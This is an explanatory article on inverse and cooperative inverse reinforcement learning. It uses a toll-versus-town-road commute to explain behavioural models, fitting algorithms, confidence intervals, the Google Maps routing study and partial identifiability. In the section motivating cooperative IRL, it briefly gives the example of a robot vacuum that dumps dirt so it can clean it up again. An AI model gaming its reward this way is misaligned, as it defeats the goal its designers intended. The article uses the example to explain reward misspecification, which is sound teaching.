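# Inferring values from behaviour with inverse and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

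## The problem of working out what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. Suppose a commuter could drive to work in about 20 minutes on a toll motorway for three pounds, but every morning she takes the free road through town, which takes 26. An observer who knows the times and the toll can infer that she seems to mind losing three pounds more than losing six minutes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the general problem as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, representing how much the agent wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for the behaviour that collects the most reward under a given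 reward function. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a later development, turns the inference into a game in which a person and a machine both try to get the person what she wants.

Inferring what someone wants from what they do can go wrong because the same behaviour can have different causes. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model travel, consider a very similar commute and list six reasons a driver might seem to avoid a tolled road. She may dislike the price, have to drop a child at school by a deadline, lack access to a vehicle, or have poor information about the roads. The GPS record may also have a gap in it, or other drivers may have clogged the tolled road that morning. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit all six as if they were preferences, so that a gap in the GPS record is mistaken for a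 taste for side streets. The observer therefore has to describe the driver's surroundings first, separately from her wants, and IRL has a standard way of doing so.

### The commute as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice using states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. In the commute, the states are home, the bridge in the middle of town, the clear motorway, the jammed motorway, and the office, where the trip ends. At home the commuter has two actions, "motorway" and "town road". The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. The town road always leads to the bridge, while the motorway is clear nine mornings out of ten and jammed otherwise. From the bridge she can take the High Street or drive along the river.

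"Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there. If she picks her road partly out of habit, then yesterday's road has to be part of the state, or we will misread her choices. The construction scales well. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) treats every road segment as a state and every permitted turn as a move between states, which gives an MDP with about 200 million states.

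Suppose her reward function takes off one point for each minute on the road and *w* points for each pound she spends. The observer wants to find out *w*, the number of minutes a pound is worth to her. On the motorway she loses 3*w* points at the toll, then 18 points if traffic flows or 38 if it jams. On the town road she loses 10 points getting to the bridge and 16 more from there, whichever street she takes.

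A policy is a rule that gives the action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action. One policy is to take the town road from home and High Street from the bridge. Another is to take the motorway with probability one in five each morning. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions. For example, she starts at home, takes the town road to the bridge, then takes High Street to the office. The observer normally has a set of demonstrations and must estimate the policy from them.

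The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*. With γ = 0.9, the 16 minutes after the bridge would count as only 14.4 when she decides at home. For single trips, researchers commonly set γ to 1 so that later rewards are not discounted, and the calculations below do the same.

The value of an action, written *Q\*(s, a)*, is the total reward she can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and then makes the best choices she can for the rest of the trip.

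$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

This comes to −10 − 16 = −26 for the town road and −3*w* − (0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 38) = −3*w* − 20 for the motorway. If a pound is worth three minutes to her (*w* = 3), the motorway scores −29, three points lower than the town road.

### From wants to behaviour

To connect a person's wants to her actions, the observer also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

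The simplest assumption is optimal choice, meaning that in every state she takes an action with the highest value. If she always drives through town, −26 must be at least −3*w* − 20, so *w* is at least 2. The observer learns only this lower bound, because her commute would look the same whether a pound was worth three minutes to her or thirty.

The assumption that she chooses optimally also breaks down when her choices vary. Suppose she takes the motorway one morning in five. The model gives those mornings a probability of zero if *w* is above 2, and gives the other mornings a probability of zero if *w* is below 2. It allows both choices only if *w* is exactly 2, which makes the two routes equally good. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such variation is normal in real data, because people in what looks like the same state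 usually act differently, while an optimal policy almost always prescribes a single action.

Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, deals with this by making better actions more likely without making them certain. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach optimal. With *w* = 3, she drives through town on 82% of mornings if β = 0.5 and on 95% if β = 1. An occasional morning on the motorway, which was impossible before, is now evidence about how close the two roads are in value to her. But the observer now has to infer β as well as *w*. She would also drive through town on 82% of mornings if *w* were 2.5 and β were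 1, so the observer cannot tell from how often she makes this one choice whether she is a careful driver with a mild dislike of tolls or a careless one who dislikes them more.

The third model is maximum causal entropy, the basis of what Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Here the person maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her own behaviour varied:

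$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

*H* is the entropy of her policy π in a given state, which is zero if she always does the same thing there and highest if she spreads her choices evenly. The weight α sets how much this variety counts. The best policy under this objective is again a softmax, with 1/α in place of β, but it uses a "soft" value in which α log Σ exp(*Q*/α) replaces the maximum over later actions. A state with several good ways onward is therefore worth more than a state with only one. At the bridge she has two equally good streets, so with α = 2 the bridge is worth −16 + 2 log 2, about −14.6, instead of −16. The value of the town road rises to −24.6, and the chance that she takes it goes from 82% to 90%, even though her reward function has not changed.

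Skalse and Abate defend the entropy term with the example of a train journey. One line is direct, and another is slightly quicker if the traveller catches every connection. A perfect planner may take the quicker one, but someone who knows they make mistakes has good reason to prefer the direct train, and the entropy term roughly captures this. Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone cares about the entropy of their own policy. They derive the same probabilities from a different starting point, one that is older in economics. They assume that each morning every action carries a small extra reward or penalty that the driver knows about and the observer does not, perhaps because it is raining or she has a parcel to post. She then always chooses the best action. If these hidden extras are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the observer cannot distinguish her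 choices from those of a maximum-entropy chooser. Having two streets to choose from at the bridge is valuable to her because she can take whichever suits her that day.

The two explanations of her motorway mornings therefore lead to the same formula. One treats those mornings as noise or slips, while the other assumes she had a good reason each time. The difference doesn't matter for predicting traffic, but working out what she values depends almost entirely on which explanation is right, and the data on her commute cannot settle that.

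### Where the idea came from

Economists inferred what people want from their choices long before computer scientists did. They call a preference inferred from actual choices, such as the commuter's detour, a revealed preference. A stated preference is one that a person reports in words, including what she says she would do in a hypothetical situation. If a survey asks the commuter whether she would pay three pounds to save six minutes, her answer is a stated preference. All three behavioural models above use only revealed preferences. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, relate IRL to revealed preference. The difference they identify is that work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single decisions, whereas in IRL each decision affects which decisions come next.

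Several fields arrived at the sequential problem separately. The Google Maps team traces it to the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control. In economics, Daniel McFadden worked out in 1973 how to estimate preferences from one-off choices with hidden extras of the kind just described. In 1987 John Rust, a co-author of the 2026 survey, extended the method to choices that unfold over time, which economists call dynamic discrete choice. Machine learning researchers later derived the same softmax formula using entropy.

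Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the problem into machine learning in 1998. He and Andrew Ng set it out formally in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The task is to find the reward function that an actor is optimising, given measurements of the actor's behaviour over time. Russell and Ng worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, found that the set is large, and proposed rules of thumb for choosing one.

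### Copying a skill and learning a person's values

Ng and Russell saw two uses for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL): acquiring skilled behaviour by watching an expert, and finding out what reward function a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. Ramachandran and Amir, who gave IRL a Bayesian form in 2007, made the same distinction between learning a policy and learning the rewards for their own sake. The answer has to meet very different requirements in each use, and failing to separate the two causes a good deal of confusion about what IRL has achieved.

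A learner can copy a skill using any reward function that leads it to perform about as well as the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the example of highway driving. Both could drive, but neither believed he could write down how a good driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians. Their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of such features, with unknown weights. The value of a policy is the same weighted sum applied to its feature totals, which measure how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average over time. If the learner's totals are within a small distance ε of the expert's, the learner does at most ε worse than the expert, whatever the true weights are, provided their overall size is within a set limit. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm gets that close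 in a limited number of rounds, and stated that it may never recover the expert's actual reward function.

The Google Maps study also mostly tests how well a model predicts behaviour. It aimed to find routes that reflect what travellers prefer, and it measured success by how often the top route matched the one a driver took. Worldwide, its learned reward function got 49.6% of car trips exactly right, against 42.8% for a hand-made rule based on travel time and penalties. That is a real gain on a huge network, but as Tran and colleagues insist, matching the paths people took is not the same as recovering their preferences.

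The difference matters when circumstances change. The commuter may take the town road to avoid the toll or because she likes driving past the river. A self-driving car that copies her will serve her equally well in either case until the toll is removed. If she was avoiding the toll, she may then prefer the other road, but the car will keep taking the town road. Economists often face this problem because they want to predict the effects of policies that no one has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied too little for anyone to observe the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want from how they behaved under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would leave most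 citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Copying the owners' old behaviour could not have produced this forecast, which could still be wrong if the estimate of what they want is wrong.

Russell and others in AI safety want IRL for this more demanding use. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, starts from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning in 1960 that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they gave it is the one they want. People are bad at specifying such goals because they fail to think of every case. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, which included his food. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning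 it up again. Learning from behaviour looks like a way round the problem, because a person who could never list everything she cares about on the road still brakes for pedestrians. But an approximate stand-in for her reward function is a much weaker guarantee here than it was for Abbeel and Ng, since a capable machine will act in situations that nobody demonstrated to it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought plain IRL was not enough. A robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A harder problem is that IRL assumes the person acts alone and efficiently, while someone who knows that a robot is learning from her would slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is. They therefore recast the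 learning problem as a cooperative game.

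## How a reward function is fitted to observed choices

The cooperative game still relies on the basic step of IRL, in which a learner infers a reward function from a record of choices. Researchers have proposed many algorithms for this step since 2000, most of which fix a specific fault in an earlier one. The commute example is simple enough to illustrate several of these faults.

### Inequalities and margins

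Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy is optimal. Every action the person passed up then gives the observer an inequality, because it cannot be worth more than the action she took. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL, sets out the general condition they proved. Relabel the actions so that the person takes action *a*₁ in every state. Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

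$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

*R* lists the reward of each state, *P* is the table of transition probabilities for the action in its subscript, and the curved sign means that no entry of the result may be negative. Multiplying *R* by the inverse matrix gives the value of each state to her if she keeps acting as before. The first bracket compares the states her own action leads to with the states that *a* leads to, so the condition requires that switching to *a* never takes her somewhere better.

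A reward function that is zero everywhere always meets this condition, because the left-hand side is then zero whatever she did. No behaviour can therefore count against the hypothesis that she wants nothing. The earlier commute example avoided this problem only because it fixed her dislike of driving at one point per minute. If she instead loses *m* points for each minute and *p* points for each pound, she loses 26*m* on the town road and 20*m* + 3*p* on the motorway on average, so always driving through town is optimal whenever *p* is at least 2*m*. Setting both to zero satisfies this, as do many other pairs of values.

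*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed picking the candidate reward function that maximises the gap in expected value between the observed action and the next best one. A cap on the size of the rewards stops the gap from growing without limit, and a penalty on their total size, weighted by λ, pushes most of them to zero. Standard linear programming software solves this problem quickly.

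The rule can give odd results. In the commute, the gap is 3*p* − 6*m*. If *m* and *p* must each lie between 0 and 1, the gap is widest at *m* = 0 and *p* = 1, which describes a woman who doesn't care how long she sits in the car. Nothing she did suggests this, but the rule picks these weights because they make her choice look as decisive as possible. Raising λ doesn't help, since above λ = 3 the penalty outweighs the gap and the answer falls back to zero. Rawat and Rust report a more general criticism from Brian Ziebart and colleagues, that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative, when real demonstrations are noisy and the chosen features always leave out something the person cared about.

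### Matching behaviour without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee needs only a policy that matches the expert's feature totals. To produce one, the learner repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats all of the policies collected so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a lead of more than ε. Some random mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the expert's totals.

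Suppose the commuter takes the motorway one morning in five, so that she averages 24.8 minutes and 60 pence a trip. The learner starts by always taking the motorway, which averages 20 minutes and costs three pounds. She spends more time and less money than the learner, so the widest-margin guess gives her a positive reward for minutes and a negative one for pounds. Under that reward, the best policy is always to drive through town, which averages 26 minutes and has no toll. Her averages lie exactly on the line between those of the two policies, so the learner can match them by taking the motorway on a random fifth of mornings. It needs only one guess at her reward to do this, even though that guess implies she prefers longer trips.

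The amount of data the method needs grows with the number of features, not the number of states. With five features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, Abbeel and Ng's bound is about 5,300 observed trips for 95% certainty. If the person being observed also cares about something missing from the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much reward the features fail to capture. The guarantee also doesn't help an observer determine whether the person really likes traffic.

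### Bayesian inference

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate reward function, starting from a prior and updating it with each observed choice. Margin rules and feature matching give no measure of confidence in their answers.

The smallest possible case has two options, A and B, and two hypotheses. Under hypothesis 1, A is worth 1 to the person and B is worth 0. Under hypothesis 2 the values are the other way round. The observer begins by thinking the hypotheses equally likely, assumes softmax choice, and sees the person pick A. If β = 1, a person who values A more picks it with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 0.73, and a person who values B more picks A with probability 0.27. Bayes' theorem then gives

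$$P(\text{hypothesis 1} \mid A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

If β = 5, the same single choice raises the probability of hypothesis 1 to 0.99. The observer chose β rather than learning it from the data, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.99 comes entirely from an assumption about how reliably the person gets what she wants. More data can also raise the probability. At β = 1, three choices of A bring it to 0.95. Each A multiplies the odds by *e* to the power β and each B divides them by the same amount, so three As and two Bs give 0.73, the same as one A.

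Because the model allows for some mistakes, a bad choice does not rule out the correct reward function. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* showed that a Bayesian observer can determine an agent's preferences accurately even when the agent's policy serves them poorly. The observer can then find a policy that serves those preferences better than the demonstrated one, which a learner that only copies the agent cannot do. This result depends on the agent's mistakes being roughly the kind the model assumes.

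### What changes when choices come in sequence

In the two-option case the observer can read the value of A straight off the hypothesis. On the commute, the value of the town road includes everything that happens after the bridge. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the usual form of the update for a set of demonstrations *D*, with β as the rationality parameter:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\beta Q^*_R(s,b)\big)}$$

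*Q\** has a subscript because each candidate reward function *R* has its own action values. Suppose the observer thinks *w*, the number of minutes a pound is worth to her, is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and assumes β is 0.5. If *w* is 3, she takes the town road with probability 0.82, as before. If *w* is 1, the town road is three points worse than the motorway, and she takes it with probability 0.18. After seeing her take the town road one morning, the observer therefore assigns a probability of 0.82 to *w* = 3. An observer who compared only the immediate costs, ten minutes to the bridge against the toll, would assign 0.93 instead.

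More decisions also don't always provide more evidence. At the bridge she chooses between High Street and the river, but both take 16 minutes whatever a pound is worth to her, so her choice doesn't change the probabilities. The formula handles each decision separately, which helps when the record is incomplete. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) identifies the ability to use partial demonstrations, or even unconnected decisions, as an advantage of the Bayesian approach.

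*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) points out that the observer has to solve for the action values again for every reward function she considers. This takes little computation for two values of *w*, but ten features with twenty possible weights each make about ten trillion combinations. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample reward functions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes how their sampler moves from one reward function to a neighbouring one. It always moves if the new one is more probable given the data, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new one's probability divided by the current one's. After one morning on the town road, a sampler at *w* = 3 that tries *w* = 1 would move there 22% of the time, since 0.18/0.82 is 0.22. In the long run, the sampler visits each reward function in proportion to its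 probability, without having to list them all.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a learner that must act on one reward function should use the average of these samples, because this minimises the reward it can expect to lose. In the example the average is 2.64, and the learner takes the town road. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the spread of the samples to choose the starting state for the person's next demonstration that would most reduce the uncertainty or most improve the learner's performance.

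### Maximum entropy

In Ramachandran and Amir's model, she favours the motorway when *w* = 2, even though all three routes are then equally good. At home she picks the motorway half the time and the town road the other half. The town road then forks, and she splits those trips evenly between High Street and the river, so each gets only 25% of the total. Rawat and Rust call this tendency to favour routes with fewer forks label bias.

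Ziebart and colleagues avoided it in 2008, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by giving probabilities to whole trajectories. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory τ is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta \cdot f(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(\theta \cdot f(\tau')\big)}$$

Here *f*(τ) contains the trajectory's feature totals, such as minutes and pounds, and θ gives the weight on each. Routes with equal reward now get equal probability, a third each in the example. Many ways of spreading her trips over the routes would match her average minutes and pounds. This formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which requires the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

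To fit the weights, the observer makes the recorded trips as probable as possible. The slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over trips, turns out to be very simple:

$$\nabla_\theta \log L = f_{\text{observed}} - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[f(\tau)\big]$$

The slope is the observed feature totals minus the totals the current weights predict. If the motorway in the commute example always takes its average of 20 minutes and α is still 2, θ is −0.5 per minute and −*w*/2 per pound. At *w* = 3, the model predicts that she takes the motorway on 10% of mornings and spends an average of 30 pence a trip, but she actually spends 60 pence. The slope for the toll weight is therefore positive, so the observer should raise that weight by lowering *w*, which means assuming she minds tolls less. The adjustment stops at *w* = 2.46, where the model predicts that she takes the motorway on 20% of mornings and all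 the feature totals match. Matching these totals is Abbeel and Ng's condition, but this method also picks out a particular reward function.

Fitting Ramachandran and Amir's model to the same mornings with β = 0.5 gives *w* = 2.92. In the maximum entropy model, the two streets beyond the bridge already account for part of the town road's appeal, so her dislike of tolls has less to explain. This isn't always an improvement, because if a mapmaker drew the river road as two parallel roads, the model would predict more drivers going through town even though nothing there had changed.

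A different problem arises when outcomes depend on chance, as on a motorway that sometimes jams. If the observer applies the trajectory formula and simply multiplies in the chance of each outcome, the exponential gives far too much weight to mornings without a jam. With α = 2, the model treats the 18-or-38-minute motorway as if it took 18.2 minutes instead of its average of 20, almost as though she could choose to avoid the jam. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues fixed this with the maximum causal entropy model described earlier, which counts only the randomness in her own choices.

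Rawat and Rust describe the resulting algorithm as a loop. A backward pass from the destination computes the soft value of every state under the current weights, which gives a policy. A forward pass follows that policy from the start to predict the feature totals. The learner then moves the weights in the direction of the difference between the observed and predicted totals, and repeats the loop. It has to solve the MDP again in each round, as Ramachandran and Amir's sampler also did.

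Loops in the road can make the backward pass diverge. A driver could circle the block any number of times, so the sum over trajectories has infinitely many terms. Each extra segment makes a route less probable, but there are more long routes than short ones. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* proves that if the penalty per segment is too small, the number of routes grows faster with length than their probability shrinks, and the sum diverges. The team had this problem in practice when the learned rewards came close to zero, and managed it with careful starting values and stopping rules.

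### The economists' version of the same calculation

Dynamic discrete choice, with its hidden extra rewards, gives the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy, and Rawat and Rust show that the agreement goes further. If the hidden extras follow the Gumbel distribution with scale α and average zero, then on the mornings when she takes action *a*, the extra attached to *a* averages

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(a) \mid a \text{ chosen}\big] = -\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

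With α = 2, the hidden extras must have been worth an average of 3.2 minutes to her on the one morning in five when she paid the toll, and about 0.45 minutes on the other four. The average over all mornings is 1.0 minutes, which equals α times the entropy of her choice at home. The entropy bonus in the machine learning version therefore equals the average hidden extra in the economic one, so fitting either model by maximum likelihood gives the same weights.

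Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, from 1988, also uses a procedure similar to that of maximum causal entropy IRL. It searches over reward functions in an outer loop and solves the MDP in an inner loop. Ramachandran and Amir's model differs because it uses the ordinary action values, which assume perfect choices later on. It therefore describes a person who may make a mistake now but expects never to make another.

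The equivalence also means that both fields share an assumption about beliefs. The observer normally supposes that the driver knows the true odds, here that the motorway jams one morning in ten, which economists call rational expectations. If she actually thinks it jams every other morning, she expects the motorway to take 28 minutes, and her avoiding it is almost no evidence of how she feels about tolls. Dynamic discrete choice can estimate beliefs as well as rewards, but only with further assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players whose beliefs about their own serves could be estimated because their reward, winning the game, was already known.

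### Avoiding the inner loop

Solving the MDP again for every guess soon becomes impractical, because the fastest exact methods take a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of states, unless the problem has some special structure. In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this by using the data to estimate how often people choose each action in each state. An observer can use those frequencies to work out how many minutes and pounds lie ahead after each action. She does this once per feature, before the search begins, so each guess at the weights needs only a weighted sum. The frequencies are noisy, especially in states that few people visit, and the noise carries over into the estimated rewards. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later reduced this error by using each estimate to recompute the choice probabilities and repeating the process.

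When the states are camera images or pages of text, hardly any state occurs twice, so state frequencies can't be counted. Rawat and Rust describe how guided cost learning, a method from 2016, dealt with this problem. It uses a neural network as the reward function, so the features don't have to be picked by hand. After each change to the reward, the learner improves its policy for only a few steps, whereas older methods solved for the policy completely. It estimates the expected feature totals from its own sampled behaviour, and reweights the samples because its policy isn't yet the right one.

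Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in the same year, goes further. It trains two programs against each other:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

The discriminator *D* takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the person rather than the learner. The learner's policy π earns more reward when *D* rates its actions as more likely to be the person's, plus a bonus for entropy. Neither program needs the transition probabilities, because the learner acts and observes the resulting states. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, class this method as a form of IRL, but it produces a copy of the behaviour rather than a reward function. The best possible discriminator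 depends only on how often the person and the learner visit each state and action. Once the copy is perfect, that discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so it carries no information about what the person wanted.

Justin Fu and colleagues showed in 2018 why this matters. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. The reward learned by the adversarial imitation method was useless for the damaged body. Their own method, adversarial IRL, builds the discriminator out of two parts:

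$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

*g* is meant to capture what the agent wants in the moment, while *h* accounts for how promising each state is, which depends on the body and the surroundings. An ant trained on *g* alone learned a new crawling gait with its remaining legs. The proof that *g* recovers the true reward, up to a constant, covers only problems where the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone. The jams on the motorway already violate those conditions.

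Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) adapted the method to people who read novels in paid instalments. A reader's state includes the text of the chapter, and nobody knows how to write down the probabilities of what the next chapter will contain. Because readers can always stop, the researchers assumed that stopping gives a reward of zero and measured all other rewards against it. They estimate that making the weaker chapters free keeps readers who are willing to pay a lot moving through the story and can increase what they buy later. Rawat and Rust caution that although methods like this don't require the observer to write down the transition probabilities, they still assume rational expectations, meaning that readers' beliefs match what happens.

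### How sure an observer can be

A point estimate such as *w* = 2.46 is of limited use without a margin of error. Suppose it came from 100 mornings, of which the commuter spent 20 on the motorway. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of motorway mornings runs from about 12% to 28%, which corresponds to a range of 2.2 to 2.9 for *w* under the maximum entropy model. This calculation is easy because *w* is the only unknown. A neural network with thousands of weights smooths its estimates to avoid fitting noise, and the resulting bias may not shrink fast enough as the data grow for the usual formula to hold. Flexible IRL methods have therefore usually lacked valid confidence intervals.

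*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026; first posted December 2025) supplies them. It starts from the fact that the logarithm of a person's choice probabilities is itself a reward function that explains her behaviour. This function only restates what she does, but it can be used to answer some questions about what she wants correctly. A trip through town by High Street combines a choice she makes 80% of the time with one she makes 50% of the time, and the logarithms add up to −0.92. For the motorway the figure is −1.61. The difference is 0.69, or 1.4 minutes after multiplying by α = 2. This equals the town road's advantage when *w* = 2.46, and the observer found it without estimating *w*.

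Differences in value between policies depend only on choice probabilities and transition probabilities, which an observer can estimate directly from data with any sufficiently accurate machine learning method. Van der Laan and colleagues then estimate how much errors in these probabilities bias the final estimate, and subtract that bias. The remaining error follows a bell curve and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories, so the usual confidence intervals apply. The same approach can answer some hypothetical questions, such as how well the person being observed would do with fewer actions to choose from. To estimate the reward itself, the observer must first fix part of it by assumption, for example that leaving the market earns nothing.

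These intervals account for sampling error but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. They assume softmax choice, a known discount factor, and a nonzero probability for every action in every state, which rules out a driver who never takes the motorway. In the commute example, Ramachandran and Amir's model gave an estimate of 2.92 for *w*, at the edge of the 2.2 to 2.9 range, so changing the behavioural model moved the estimate about as far as sampling error plausibly could.

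### What 110 million trips revealed

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports the largest published test of IRL. The team trained on 110 million trips, sampled from two weeks of journeys by people using turn-by-turn navigation. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments. The team removed trips with loops, poor GPS or unusual length, and tested the result on trips from different dates.

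The hand-made baseline penalised things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The learned reward function had 360 million parameters, most of them separate adjustments for individual road segments. In its behavioural model, the driver chooses the first few segments by softmax, as in maximum entropy IRL, and then follows the best remaining route. With a ten-segment lookahead, the model gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than full maximum entropy. The team suggest that people may plan like this, weighing up the nearby options and approximating the rest.

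The study's headline improvement of 16 to 24% is relative. The 16% is the worldwide gain in exact matches for cars given earlier. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which exact matches rose from 45% to 56%. This gain was measured in only nine metropolitan areas because the team had no worldwide data for two-wheelers. The overlap between predicted and actual routes, a more lenient measure, rose from 69% to 72% for cars worldwide.

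These figures measure prediction, and the study's comparisons suggest that they reveal little about what drivers value. The team compared several behavioural models in the nine areas, using the same rich form of reward function for each. Ramachandran and Amir's model matched 49.9% of car trips, maximum entropy 50.1% and the compromise 50.3%. The first two predict almost equally well here, yet on the commute, switching between them changed the estimated value of a pound by nearly half a minute. Making the reward function more detailed improved prediction much more, since the compromise model matched only 45.5% of trips with a simple weighted sum of road features.

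Some of that detail has nothing to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the algorithm gave the gated segment a large positive reward to cancel the map's mistake. In Spokane, it gave a large negative reward to a stretch that the map showed as open but that posts blocked. These corrections work very well for choosing routes, but the Nottingham reward doesn't show that drivers like the gate.

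The team also trained separate reward functions for different regions, found that each did worse in the other regions, and attributed this to local preferences. Differences in traffic or map quality could have the same effect. Because everyone in the data had navigation switched on, some of them were presumably following directions. The team acknowledge that the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer.

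A more convincing test would change the drivers' circumstances and check whether the learned reward function predicts what they do next. Economists have done this in other settings. In a 2006 study cited by Rawat and Rust, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model to the untreated group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would respond. A similar test for Google Maps would fit the reward function before a city introduces a toll, then check whether it predicts which drivers switch roads.

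## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose the observer has an unlimited record of the commuter's mornings and knows exactly how her wants turn into choices, including how reliably she picks the better road. This removes sampling error and doubt about the behavioural model, but the observer still can't work out her reward function, because several reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour. Researchers call this partial identifiability.

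The problem didn't show up in the earlier calculations because they assumed that she loses one point for every minute on the road. Without that assumption, we can learn from her choices only how the whole drive through town compares with the motorway. She may still lose 10 points before the bridge and 16 after it, or she may hate the first stretch, lose all 26 points there and not mind the rest. She would choose each route with the same frequency in both cases. But suppose her firm moves to an office beside the bridge, and she could get there on a bus ride that loses her 15 points. She should drive if she loses 10 points on the first stretch and take the bus if she loses 26.

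### Scale and added constants

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. A softmax chooser with doubled rewards would pick the better action more reliably, but halving β cancels this exactly. An observer who has to estimate β therefore can't detect the change.

Adding the same constant to every reward also usually leaves the best policy unchanged. With γ = 0.9, an extra point at every step adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 points to the value of every policy. This only works if all policies run for the same number of steps. On a trip that ends on arrival, an extra point per step favours routes with more steps, and a large enough bonus would make circling the block forever better for the commuter than arriving.

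Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity representational and consider it superficial, since it concerns only how one writes the reward function. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, because an observer could remove it by watching the person in other environments.

### Potential shaping

Much of the harmful ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), its potential, and change the reward for each move from *s* to *s'* as follows:

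$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

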